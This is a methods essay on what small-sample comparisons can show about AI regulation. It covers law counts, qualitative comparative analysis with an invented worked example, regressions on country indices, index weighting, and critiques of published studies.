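# Small-sample comparative methods in AI governance research: what they can and cannot show

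## Why lessons about AI regulation rest on so few cases

Researchers compare countries to learn why governments regulate artificial intelligence as they do and what happens afterward. Their methods come from political science and economics, where the number of countries has long limited research on wars, welfare states and trade agreements. AI regulation offers even fewer cases, because few countries have passed a broad AI law and most of those laws have been in force for less than two years.

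A *case* is the unit a study compares, usually a country but sometimes an incident, a province or a single law. The *outcome* is what the study tries to explain, such as whether a country adopts an AI law or how many AI patents its firms file. A *condition* is a feature of a case that may help to produce the outcome, such as national wealth or membership of the European Union. Researchers who use regression call it an explanatory variable.

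### What a comparative lesson claims

Policy lessons tend to take the form "if a country adopts X, Y will follow". Suppose investment in South Korean AI start-ups falls in 2027, the year after the country's AI law came into force, and a commentator warns other governments to expect the same. The fall alone is weak evidence for this warning, since investment might have dropped anyway because interest rates rose or investors preferred American firms. The commentator needs to know what Korean investment would have been in 2027 without the law. This is called the *counterfactual*, and the law's effect is the difference between it and actual investment.

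Nobody can observe what would have happened in Korea without the law, so every method needs a substitute. Researchers can use Korea's record before the law if they assume that nothing else important changed, or Japan's record over the same months if they assume that the two countries would otherwise have changed in the same way. The peculiarities of individual countries tend to average out across several hundred cases but not across three or four, so one unusual year in Japan can produce the whole finding. Anyone who uses the finding to advise another government, such as Brazil's, must also assume that whatever made the law work as it did in Korea is present there too.

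### How many countries have AI laws and strategies

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), provides a standard count of AI laws. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) found that 14 of the 19 countries in the G20, a forum of large economies, passed at least one AI-related law between 2016 and 2025. The United States passed 25, South Korea 17, and France and Japan 10 each, while Argentina, Canada, China and India passed one each. The group added 11 laws in 2025. Because the 2026 edition covers only the G20, the series' latest worldwide figure comes from the previous year's edition. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found that 39 of 114 countries had passed at least one such law by the end of 2024, for a total of 204 laws.

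These figures count laws that mention AI, whether or not they regulate it. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) describes automated searches of legislative websites for terms such as "machine learning", followed by AI-based analysis of the texts and manual checks. Each law counts once, whatever its importance. The examples in the 2025 edition include a Belgian decree that sets up an advisory committee and a French law that lets a media regulator use AI to detect copyright infringement, neither of which restricts what an AI developer may do.

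Counts of AI laws depend heavily on the counting rule. Russia's total fell from 20 laws up to 2024 in the 2025 edition to 5 up to 2025 in the 2026 edition, while China's fell from 4 to 1 and Japan's rose from 4 to 10. A running total of laws passed cannot fall, so the drops must come from the change of method that Stanford HAI acknowledges in a footnote. A researcher using these counts as the outcome would have placed Russia level with Portugal near the top of the world one year and in the middle of the G20 the next. China's single law is also a poor measure of how much the country regulates. *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) reports that China works through several regulations under its Cyberspace Administration. A count of legislation probably misses most of them.

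National AI strategies, in which governments set out their aims for the technology, are more common than laws. The 2026 edition maps them by year of adoption but gives no total. It reports that emerging economies produced more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024, and it lists Ethiopia, Nigeria, Nepal and Jamaica among the countries with new ones. As of March 2025, OECD.AI, the policy observatory of a group of mostly rich countries, listed over 1,000 AI policy initiatives from 69 countries, territories and the EU in *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), but "initiative" is a much wider category than "strategy".

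Jones (2023), in *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, observes that governments often, if not always, begin with a strategy or an ethics policy and legislate later. Researchers therefore have more strategies than laws to study, but a strategy is a weaker commitment than a law. Stanford HAI advises readers to treat strategies as "policy intent rather than actual progress".

### How long the rules have been in force

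Researchers can estimate the effects of regulation only where binding rules have applied to firms for long enough to change their conduct. Most of the laws counted above do not meet this condition.

The EU's AI Act is the best-known candidate. Its bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Enforcement began only in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. EU legislators postponed them in May 2026, partly because the standards bodies had missed their deadlines. Today, a study of the high-risk rules could at most measure how firms behave in anticipation of them.

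South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*). Vietnam's law followed on 1 March, but most providers and deployers of existing systems have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Sources also disagree about which laws count as comprehensive. Yoo ranks South Korea's as the second in the world, but The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advances Human-Centered AI With New Law, Governance Program, and UNESCO Assessment* also calls Kazakhstan's law a comprehensive framework, and that law took effect four days earlier, on 18 January.

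China has the longest record. Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations* lists rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered media) in January 2023, and on generative AI services in August 2023. That is enough time for effects to appear, but only in one country, whose political system and technology industry have no close match elsewhere. The United States, the obvious comparison by industry size, has no national AI law. Chee adds that Colorado enacted rules and then limited them, and that Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and sector-specific rules.

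Anyone who wants three years of experience with binding national rules can therefore choose, among all these jurisdictions, only China.

### Three families of method

One response to the shortage of cases is qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which uses Boolean logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") to find combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. A typical study has between ten and fifty cases. It might find that countries pass AI laws when they have either a strong data protection authority and close trade ties with the EU, or a large AI industry and a recent scandal. QCA is useful because countries can reach the same outcome by different routes, which an average across all of them would hide.

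Regressions on country indices estimate the average difference in an outcome between countries that differ in one condition but are alike in the others. The samples range from a few dozen countries to nearly all of them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranks 80 countries. In the Government AI Readiness Index, compiled for the consultancy Oxford Insights, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) score 195 countries on 69 indicators. However, countries with missing data drop out of the analysis, and the 27 members of the EU share one AI Act, so they supply far fewer than 27 separate decisions to regulate.

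Close comparison examines two to six cases, which may be countries, laws or incidents from a database of reported AI failures. The researcher reads drafts, interviews officials and traces the order of events. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about what this can prove. Some hold that all causal inference follows the same logic, and that a handful of cases contains too little information to separate one cause from another. Others reply that a single piece of evidence from inside a case can be enough to establish a cause, as a smoking gun can be in a murder investigation. For example, a leaked memo in which a minister explains why she copied a clause from the EU would establish why the clause is there, but not how it later affected the country's firms.

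### Confounding and overfitting

All of these methods have two risks, and a small example from the AI Index shows both. Besides laws, Stanford HAI reports how many AI models developers in various countries had released by 2025.

| Country | AI-related laws, 2016–25 | AI models released by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 | 1,618 |
| France | 10 | 141 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 229 |
| China | 1 | 849 |
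| Canada | 1 | 125 |

The United States leads on both measures, but this doesn't show that laws produce models. A large technology industry builds models and also gives legislators more to regulate. When a third factor influences both the condition and the outcome, the two can be correlated even if neither affects the other. This is called *confounding*. The usual remedy is to compare countries that are alike in the third factor, here the size of the industry. But the only country in the table with an industry close in size to the American one is China, which differs from the United States in many other ways.

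*Overfitting* means fitting an explanation to accidents of the cases at hand, so that it fails on new ones. Take only the first three countries in the table, and let *x* be the number of laws and *y* the number of models. The curve

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*²

has three adjustable numbers. With *a* ≈ 741.4, *b* ≈ −123.4 and *c* ≈ 6.34 it passes through all three countries exactly. It even comes with a policy lesson: the curve falls until a country has about ten laws and rises afterwards, so the first AI laws must drive developers away and later ones bring them back. Now apply it to the two countries that played no part in the fitting. China and Canada have one law each, and for both the formula gives 624 models. China released 849 and Canada 125.

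Three adjustable numbers can match any three outcomes, so the curve would have fit the annual rainfall of Washington, Paris and London just as well. The perfect fit was guaranteed and is therefore no evidence about AI laws. In larger samples too, *n* adjustable parts can reproduce *n* outcomes exactly, barring coincidences such as two countries with identical conditions.

The adjustable parts differ by method. In a regression, they are the coefficients. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes another ranking, the Global AI Index, which scores 83 countries on 83 indicators. A regression that gave each indicator its own weight could reproduce practically any outcome for those countries. Researchers avoid this by using a few indicators or a single combined score, but if they try many selections and keep the one that fits best, they regain much of that flexibility. In QCA, the adjustable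 parts are the combinations of conditions. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and if each of twenty countries has its own, the combinations will "explain" any pattern of adoption. A close comparison of two countries has no formula to adjust, but the countries will differ in many ways, and the researcher chooses which difference to present as the cause.

Reducing the risk of confounding increases the risk of overfitting, and vice versa. To deal with confounding, a researcher adds conditions (wealth, size of industry, type of government), and each addition brings the number of adjustable parts closer to the number of cases. This matters after three or four conditions in a study of 14 countries, but hardly matters in a study of 5,000 firms.

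### Describing, explaining adoption and estimating effects

How serious these problems are depends on the purpose of the comparison. Some studies only describe, as Jones does in observing that strategies usually come before laws in the countries in the tracker. That observation requires sound definitions and careful coding, as the Russian figures showed, but no counterfactual.

Other studies examine why states choose a policy, such as why Vietnam legislated while Singapore kept to voluntary frameworks. This is a causal question, so confounding and overfitting both apply. But data are available, because the outcome is known once a parliament votes, countries without a law are as informative as countries with one, and officials leave records of their reasons. The main difficulty is that governments copy each other. The Star's *Vietnam AI law takes effect, first in South-East Asia* (2026) describes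 the Vietnamese law as requiring human control of AI along the lines of the EU's act, and Baker McKenzie finds many terms in the Vietnamese law that resemble the European ones. A study that treats Vietnam's and the EU's decisions as independent therefore overstates how much evidence it has.

Governments usually want to know what effect a policy has, and this is the question that requires the most data. Answering it takes everything needed to explain why a policy was adopted, plus rules that have been in force for some time, authorities that enforce them, measures of the outcome before and after, and comparable places that the rules did not affect. Such places are hard to find for AI because the large developers sell everywhere. Under the Korean act, a foreign company may have to appoint a representative in the country once it passes any one of several thresholds, including a million average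 daily users there, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. If an American developer changes its product worldwide to comply, the law also affects Japan, so researchers can no longer use Japan to estimate what would have happened in Korea without the law.

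## The case for qualitative comparative analysis

Regression averages can mislead when conditions work only in combination. Suppose close trade ties with the EU push a country towards an AI law only if it has a strong data protection authority ready to draft and enforce one. If half the countries have such an authority, a regression that omits the combination will give about half the effect found in those countries, an estimate that is wrong for every country. Regression can include combinations, but each one adds another number to estimate, and a model that allows for every combination of three conditions already has eight.

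The American sociologist Charles Ragin introduced QCA in 1987 for outcomes of this kind. Rubinson and Ragin (2025) report in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research* that a bibliography of QCA and related methods now lists almost 2,500 publications.

### Why compare combinations

Proponents of QCA start from the way historians and area specialists already reason. Someone explaining a revolution usually assumes that the harvest and the army each mattered only given the other, so they don't ask what percentage each contributed. Rubinson and Ragin explicitly assume that nobody can separate the contributions of the parts of a combination, and they say that a researcher who wants the separate effect of each condition should use another method.

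In qualitative comparative analysis, *equifinality* means that several routes can lead to the same outcome. A condition can therefore matter without being necessary or sufficient for that outcome. Suppose one route to an AI law combines a data protection authority with EU trade, and another runs through a scandal. The first route requires the authority, but countries can also reach an AI law by the second route. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called this kind of condition an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient combination.

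The causes of an outcome may also differ from the causes of its absence. Rubinson and Ragin illustrate this with interviews of 39 Mexican women whom the United States had recently sent back across the border. Every route to planning another crossing included strong ties to the United States. Two of the three routes to having no such plan included weak ties, but the third instead combined education and a job at home with a long journey and an encounter with bandits. The routes accounted for only about half of each outcome.

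QCA researchers are supposed to use their knowledge of the cases to check their results. When two countries share the same conditions and only one has an AI law, a regression analyst leaves the discrepancy in the error term. A QCA researcher goes back to the two countries and asks whether one of them is in the wrong category, whether a condition is missing, or whether chance made the difference. This is probably the best argument for using QCA to study AI regulation, where the sample is still small enough for a researcher to read every law. However, a researcher who keeps revising the conditions until the contradictions disappear may be overfitting, and critics have used simulated data to argue that QCA can find patterns in noise.

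QCA's proponents use it in different ways. In *Designing Research With Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*, Thomann and Maggetti distinguish approaches that rely on knowledge of cases from those that concentrate on conditions, and exploratory designs from those that draw partly on deduction from theory. They ask researchers to state which mode of reasoning they use, how they ensure that the result is valid for the cases studied, and how far they expect it to hold beyond those cases.

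Ragin himself makes modest claims for the method. He and Rubinson call QCA a descriptive technique that finds which combinations of conditions go with an outcome but "cannot tell you why". They think researchers can make causal inferences only at the level of the individual case. They add that all the major textbooks, including Schneider and Wagemann's *Set-Theoretic Methods for the Social Sciences* (2012), require researchers to interpret the formulas in light of theory and the cases.

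### A worked example

In an invented example, a researcher compares six countries to see which combinations of three conditions go with a strict AI law (Y). The conditions are a strong data protection authority (A), close trade ties with the EU (T) and a recent AI scandal (S).

The researcher begins with calibration. For T, the raw data are the share of each country's exports that goes to the EU. Suppose she decides that 40% or more means full membership in the set of countries with close ties, 5% or less means full non-membership, and 20% is the crossover point. With straight lines between these values, Corland's 24% becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (24 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.6, and Delmia's 8% becomes 0.5 × (8 − 5)/(20 − 5) = 0.1. (Software often uses an S-shaped curve instead.) A country at 45% and one at 70% both score 1, because she has decided that differences above 40% are irrelevant to her question.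 She needs reasons from outside the data for these choices, since a crossover point of 25% would have put Corland below 0.5, more outside the set than in it.

| Country | Authority (A) | EU trade (T) | Scandal (S) | Strict law (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arland | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Borvia | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Corland | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Delmia | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Estria | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
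| Fenmark | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In fuzzy sets, "not" (~) subtracts a score from 1, "and" (·) takes the lowest score, and "or" (+) takes the highest. Corland's membership in A·T·~S (authority and trade ties without a scandal) is therefore the lowest of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, which is 0.6. If none of a country's scores is exactly 0.5, its membership is above 0.5 in exactly one combination, and the researcher places it in that combination's row of the truth table.

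She then calculates how well each row fits the outcome. Let X be a country's membership in the row, and let each sum run over all six countries:

consistency = Σ min(X, Y) / Σ X

coverage = Σ min(X, Y) / Σ Y

PRI = [Σ min(X, Y) − Σ min(X, Y, 1 − Y)] / [Σ X − Σ min(X, Y, 1 − Y)]

For A·T·~S, the six memberships are 0.3, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 2.1. Borvia is the only country whose membership in the row (0.8) exceeds its membership in the set of countries with strict laws (0.6). The numerator is therefore 2.1 − 0.2 = 1.9, and consistency is 1.9/2.1 = 0.90.

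| A | T | S | Countries | Consistency | PRI | Leads to a strict law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Arland | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Borvia, Corland | 0.90 | 0.78 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Delmia | 0.93 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Estria | 0.69 | 0.29 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Fenmark | 0.60 | 0.00 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | none | – | – | Unknown |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none | – | – | Unknown |
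| 0 | 1 | 0 | none | – | – | Unknown |

Fenmark's row shows why researchers need PRI. Fenmark, the only country that belongs mostly to this row, has practically no AI law, yet the row scores 0.60 for consistency. The other countries each belong to the row slightly, and such small memberships count as support for almost any outcome. Corland's membership of 0.3, for example, is no higher than its score for having a strict law (0.7) or for lacking one (0.3), so it counts as support for both. PRI removes this double support, and Fenmark's row has no other support.

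The last column depends on two thresholds. The frequency threshold is the number of cases a row needs for the researcher to interpret it. With six countries it can hardly be more than one, and the three rows with no cases are logical remainders. For the consistency threshold, Rubinson and Ragin recommend at least 0.80 when the cases are countries or organisations, and note that small studies often use 0.90 or more. Here 0.80 and 0.90 give the same results, but at 0.95 only Arland's row would meet the threshold.

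Now the researcher simplifies by Boolean algebra. Two rows that both lead to the outcome and differ in a single condition can merge, because that condition made no difference in that context. Arland's row (A·T·S) and that of Borvia and Corland (A·T·~S) differ only in the scandal, so they become A·T. Delmia's row differs from each of the others in at least two conditions and stays as it is:

A·T + ~A·~T·S → Y

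The countries with strict laws either had a strong authority and close EU trade ties, or had neither but had gone through a scandal. The first route (A·T) has a consistency of 0.92 and a coverage of 0.73. The second, Delmia's, has a consistency of 0.93 and a coverage of 0.42. Together, the two routes have a consistency of 0.91 and a coverage of 0.94. The separate coverages add up to more than 0.94 because countries can belong partly to both routes.

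The researcher then checks whether any condition is necessary, meaning that the outcome rarely occurs without it. The score for this is again Σ min(X, Y) / Σ Y, and the usual threshold is 0.9. The authority scores highest, at 0.82, so none of the three conditions is necessary. The researcher also repeats the analysis for the absence of a strict law. Estria's and Fenmark's rows merge into ~T·~S (no close trade ties and no scandal), and the authority drops out. This formula is not the exact opposite of the formula for presence because three rows are empty. The two would have been exact opposites if every row had contained a country and been clearly coded one way or the other.

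### Three solutions from one truth table

The formula above is the *conservative* solution (called "complex" in some software), which uses only rows that contain cases. The researcher can also make assumptions about what would have happened in the empty rows.

For the *intermediate* solution, she makes only assumptions that fit what she already believes about the conditions. Suppose she expects each of the three to encourage strict laws. Delmia passed one after a scandal without a strong authority or close trade ties, so she assumes that a country with a scandal and one of the other two conditions would have done so too. Two of the empty rows then lead to the outcome, which means that all four rows with a scandal do, and Delmia's route simplifies to S.

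The *parsimonious* solution uses any assumption about the empty rows, plausible or not, that shortens the formula. Here that means also assuming that a country with trade ties but no authority and no scandal would have passed a strict law, which removes the authority from the formula.

| Solution | Formula | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | A·T + ~A·~T·S | 0.91 | 0.94 |
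| Intermediate | A·T + S | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Parsimonious | T + S | 0.82 | 0.94 |

All three solutions pass the 0.80 threshold, but they support different advice. Someone who reads the parsimonious solution as causal would tell a country without a data protection authority that close trade ties with the EU are enough to produce a strict law. None of the six countries has close trade ties without an authority, so the cases cannot confirm or refute this. Rubinson and Ragin generally prefer the intermediate solution where earlier research supports the expectations and the conservative one where it does not. They treat it as standard practice to report the parsimonious solution alongside at least one of these. Other methodologists disagree about which solution should be read as causal.

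### What QCA studies of AI governance have found

Several studies examine how a country's political regime shapes its AI policy, and their findings depend on the outcome they choose. *The politics of AI* (Filgueiras, 2022) compared 30 developing countries using OECD data and the Bertelsmann Stiftung's Transformation Index, which rates political and economic institutions. Filgueiras found that authoritarian states did better at producing AI development.

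Filgueiras claims to explain the link between political institutions and AI development, since he writes of the causal mechanism between them. By Ragin's standard, a pattern across 30 countries can suggest a mechanism but cannot establish it. Establishing it would take evidence from inside the states, such as records of a ministry steering money and data to AI firms. The pattern may also exist because the authoritarian states were larger or invested in technology earlier. The result does not extend to rich countries.

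Success in developing AI does not imply that a government uses it responsibly. In *Ready but irresponsible?*, Nzobonimpa and Savard (2023) used the Oxford Insights readiness index to ask why readiness does not always come with accountability, even in some of the most advanced democracies. The descriptive claim needs little statistical support, because a few clear examples are enough to show that a government can be ready without being accountable. They conclude that governments need privacy, transparency, inclusion and accountability to handle AI responsibly. They present this as an explanation, but it is partly a definition of "responsibly", and no comparison of countries could refute that part.

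In *What explains governments interest in artificial intelligence?*, Fatima, Desouza and colleagues (2021) scored 34 national AI plans on how fully each covered public services, data, research, ethics and governance. They used 17 country measures to build five conditions: democracy, effective government, orientation towards reform, political participation and technical environment. They found that democracies with a weak technical base, such as New Zealand, India and Italy, were more likely to give ethics a prominent place in their plans. Twelve technically stronger democracies, including Canada and the United Kingdom, did not give ethics this prominence.

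The finding about ethics illustrates the appeal of QCA, because neither condition by itself is strongly related to attention to ethics. Across the 34 countries, the correlation is 0.21 for democracy and −0.28 for the technical environment. Fatima and colleagues take such weak correlations as a sign that QCA was the right choice, but the correlations would also be weak if the conditions did not matter. The routes to prominent ethics also account for less than half of the outcome (coverage 0.43). The proposed explanation, that technically weak democracies want to protect themselves from foreign AI tools, is a guess that interviews or drafting records could test.

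Fatima and colleagues' result on research is harder to defend. They found no combination of conditions associated with either strong or weak coverage of research, and they infer that strong research is a precondition for having a national plan at all. But every country in their sample had a plan. To identify a precondition, they would have needed to study countries without plans, and they acknowledge elsewhere that they cannot say why those countries have none.

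Two further studies, by an overlapping team, use national culture as the condition. Both rely on the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who scored countries on traits such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. In *National AI Strategic Plans for the Public versus Private Sectors*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2024) applied four of these traits to the plans of 34 countries. They found that countries high in collectivism and in task orientation tended to have more detailed plans. They mostly use descriptive wording, writing that certain cultures "are linked to" certain plans.

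The same three researchers published a study of 33 countries in 2025 that makes larger claims. Their university's summary for managers, QUT's *The hidden driver of AI success*, presents national culture as a far stronger predictor of AI readiness than strategic ambition is. That compares the separate effects of two conditions, which Rubinson and Ragin say QCA cannot do. The summary also makes a more modest claim, that culture shapes readiness strongly but plans only loosely. QCA can support that claim by showing that combinations of cultural conditions fit readiness better than they fit plans.

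The study also found that half of the cultural dimensions mattered only in combination with others, and that several combinations led to high or low readiness. QUT therefore advises governments to learn from culturally similar countries instead of copying the leaders. This advice assumes that culture causes readiness and does not merely accompany wealth or good universities. The small number of countries is also a problem. Hofstede's full model has six dimensions, which allow 64 combinations, so an analysis of 33 countries that used all six would leave at least 31 combinations without a case. Sun (2025), who asked why states centralise or decentralise AI governance, used only three conditions, which allow eight combinations.

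Chinese provinces suit QCA better than countries do, because they share a national government and a legal system. *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh) examines how 30 of them responded to the national AI plan of July 2017. The descriptive part of the study counts terms in policy documents and shows that the central government stressed international competition and security, while the provinces wrote mostly about their own economies.

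The QCA part claims to explain, speaking of causal pathways. Khanal and colleagues used four conditions: private-sector AI capacity, academic AI capacity, income per head and the political authority of the province, which they measured by its ties to members of the Communist Party's Central Committee. They ranked the provinces on the first, second and fourth of these and on the main outcomes before calibrating. For the adoption of a long-term provincial plan they found two routes:

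academic capacity + private-sector capacity · political authority → plan

Anyone can check this in the published truth table. Provinces occupy 13 of the 16 rows. All eight rows with strong academic capacity lead to a plan, so that route requires none of the other three conditions. Consistency and PRI are identical in every row because adoption is a yes-or-no outcome, so no province can count towards both a plan and its absence. No province combines private-sector capacity with weak academic capacity and weak political authority. If a researcher assumed that such provinces would also adopt plans, private-sector capacity would be enough by itself for adoption.

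The fit is almost perfect, with consistency of about 0.98 on both routes, but there was little variation to explain, since 24 of the 30 provinces adopted a plan. All 18 provinces on at least one route adopted one, as did six of the 12 on neither. Khanal and colleagues remark on how trivial the result is.

Their analysis of speed is more ambitious. They find one route to faster adoption, which combines private-sector capacity and political authority with weaker academic capacity, and they list Anhui, Fujian, Guangdong and Shandong as the cases. The route's consistency of 0.86 is above the usual threshold. But by the study's own count, Anhui took 623 days and ranked 18th of the 24 adopters, and Guangdong ranked 13th, so two of the four provinces on the route were in the slower half. The three fastest adopters, Guizhou, Jiangxi and Zhejiang, were not on it. A province is listed because it has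 the conditions, whether or not it adopted quickly.

The paper also contains reporting errors. The appendix gives Beijing, which ranks first in political authority, a membership score of 0.04 and Yunnan, which ranks 28th, a score of 0.97. That column is therefore reversed, although the truth tables put Beijing among the strong provinces. In the analysis of policy instrument variety, Fujian, Anhui and Shandong have lower political authority in the text but high political authority in the results table. Readers can find these errors only because Khanal and colleagues published their data, which is to their credit. Thomann (2022), a QCA specialist, warns more broadly in *Approaches to qualitative comparative analysis and good practices* that applications too often fall short of the standards methodologists recommend.

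The study is most convincing when it moves from the formulas to a single province, Guangxi. Guangxi is weak on the study's measures of capacity, but it adopted a plan within 251 days and used all five types of policy instrument. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to provincial leaders who were enthusiastic about technology and saw AI as a way to build ties with neighbouring South-East Asia, and they point to the AI summits that Guangxi has hosted since 2019. Ragin recommends returning to the cases in this way, and here it produced a plausible cause that none of the four conditions captures. Testing it would require coding leaders' commitment in all 30 provinces, and adding a fifth condition would increase the truth table from 16 rows to 32.

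## The case for country indices and regressions

An extra condition adds only one coefficient to an ordinary regression but doubles the number of rows in a QCA truth table. Researchers who use country indices also have far more cases from which to estimate that coefficient. The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s AI Preparedness Index covers 174 countries, the Government AI Readiness Index (Iida and colleagues) covers 195, and *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) covers 135.

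### What indices and regressions offer

Wide coverage makes estimates more precise. Suppose the correlation between national wealth and attention to AI ethics is 0.2 in a sample. With 40 countries, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true correlations compatible with the data) runs from −0.12 to 0.48, so the researcher cannot rule out zero. With 174 countries, it runs from 0.05 to 0.34. This gain depends on each country supplying separate evidence. Wide coverage also gives researchers less room to pick countries that suit their argument than they would have if they compared only four.

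Index-makers assess Ghana and Germany on the same questions and publish their scoring rules, so a reader who disagrees with a rule can change it and recalculate. Publishing the scores also makes errors easier to find. Oxford Insights released its 2025 index in December 2025 with incorrect scores and replaced it in January 2026. BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (2025) gives the original ranks for three countries that later moved: China from 6th to 8th, South Korea from 8th to 5th, and Vietnam from 57th to 45th.

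Regressions also state how uncertain their estimates are. In the equation

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *cz*

let *y* be a country's number of AI policies, *x* its democracy score and *z* its income. The coefficient *b* then estimates how many more policies a country has for each extra point of democracy, compared with equally rich countries. Alongside it comes a standard error, which measures how uncertain *b* is. QCA's consistency score has no such companion: a score of 0.9 from six countries looks the same as one from sixty.

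McIlvaney's (2025) undergraduate thesis, *Exploring National Artificial Intelligence Policy Trajectories Through Democracy*, tested whether democracy predicts the number of AI policies in 69 countries. Financial support and regulation policies seemed to become less common as democracy increased, but no result was statistically significant at the 5% level. McIlvaney calls the findings inconclusive and blames the small sample. This is more useful than a confident claim would have been, because it shows that 69 countries were too few to answer the question.

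Regression can also be used for description. *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon 2025), a World Bank paper, predicts each country's IMF score from its economic complexity, meaning the range and sophistication of its exports and research. Countries "overperform" if they beat this prediction and score above the average and median for their income group. Rwanda and Ghana qualify alongside Singapore and Denmark. Mandon weights countries by population, reports that an unweighted regression produces the same list, and publishes his replication material. The list can help a government choose examples to study, but it cannot show which policies raised the scores, because the gap between actual and predicted scores reflects everything that economic complexity leaves out.

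### How a composite index is built

Index-makers begin by choosing indicators that fit their question. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) separates indices of AI development and adoption, including the Oxford and IMF ones, from indices of governance and responsibility. For 2025, Iida and colleagues widened their question from the use of AI in public services to how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. *Data Critique*, a student project on the 2024 edition, describes 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars. The 2025 edition has 69 indicators in 14 dimensions and six pillars. China rose from 23rd to 8th between the two editions, but because the question and the indicators also changed, that rise is not a measure of one year's progress.

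The next step is normalising, which puts dollars, patents and yes-or-no answers on a common scale. A simple method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100:

score = 100 × (*x* − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, instead measure each country's distance from the average:

score = 50 + 25 × (*x* − mean) / spread

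They cut off results below 0 and above 100. With either method, a country's score depends on which other countries are in the sample. AGILE grew from 14 countries to 40 between its first two editions, so a country's score could have changed without any change in the country itself.

Finally, index-makers choose weights and add up the pillar scores, so a strong pillar can compensate for a weak one. Adeleke and colleagues try to limit this with a penalty for government uses of AI that they consider an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. They multiply a country's total by 0.96 for one documented case and by 0.90 for four or more. The penalty affects 35 countries. They intend it to prevent good scores elsewhere from offsetting such failures, but it only makes offsetting harder. A country with a raw score of 70 and four documented cases ends with 63, still ahead of a country with no cases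 and a score of 60.

### A change of weights that reverses a ranking

China ranks 8th and Australia 9th in the corrected Oxford index. Iida and colleagues publish the pillar scores below. The weights are estimates, but they reproduce the published order of the top 40 countries, so they are probably very close to the real ones.

| Pillar | Estimated weight | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 10% | 92.50 | 100.00 |
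| AI infrastructure | 25% | 78.36 | 70.02 |
| Governance | 15% | 91.14 | 79.04 |
| Public sector adoption | 15% | 49.02 | 82.67 |
| Development and diffusion | 25% | 74.67 | 62.70 |
| Resilience | 10% | 77.34 | 82.94 |
| **Total with these weights** | | **76.3** | **75.7** |
| **Total with equal weights** | | **77.2** | **79.6** |

China's total is 0.10 × 92.50 + 0.25 × 78.36 + 0.15 × 91.14 + 0.15 × 49.02 + 0.25 × 74.67 + 0.10 × 77.34 = 76.3. The 2024 edition used equal weights, which give less weight to infrastructure and to development and diffusion, where China leads. Under equal weights, Australia would rank 7th and China 12th.

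The weights reflect a view of what matters, so no fact about either country can settle which weights are right. The pillar scores are uncertain too. Iida and colleagues believe that their index understates China's capabilities, partly because outsiders have little access to data on how China deploys AI. This may explain some of China's low score for public sector adoption.

Index-makers reply that other sensible modelling choices usually don't change the broad picture. Adeleke and colleagues had independent auditors test their choices and report that the framework is robust overall, although other assumptions would change some scores and ranks. That seems a fair defence of comparisons between countries far apart in the table, but it doesn't support a conclusion that depends on 8th place being better than 9th. A researcher who uses an index in a regression should rerun the analysis with other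 weights.

### Circular studies

Gürsoy (2025), in *Are We Ready for Artificial Intelligence?*, looked for the causes of AI readiness in 174 countries. The outcome was the IMF's AI Preparedness Index. The conditions were digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. But the IMF calculates the index by adding up these same four components:

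preparedness = infrastructure + human capital + innovation + regulation

In Gürsoy's table, the average scores for the components add up to the average for the index, apart from rounding. The component averages are 0.109, 0.122, 0.113 and 0.121, which total 0.465, and the index average is 0.467.

Using QCA, Gürsoy found that all four conditions were necessary for preparedness and concluded that the results confirmed all four hypotheses. But the preparedness score is the sum of these four conditions, so a country that is high on all of them is almost certain to have a high score. Among the 58 countries that were, the consistency with high preparedness was 0.999. A regression would have had the same problem. It would have given each component a coefficient of 1 and fitted perfectly, even if the components had been random numbers and the score their sum.

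The truth table's only real finding is that the four components tend to go together. In 110 of the 174 countries, they were either all high (58) or all low (52). This makes it hard for any method to separate their effects on something outside the index, such as productivity.

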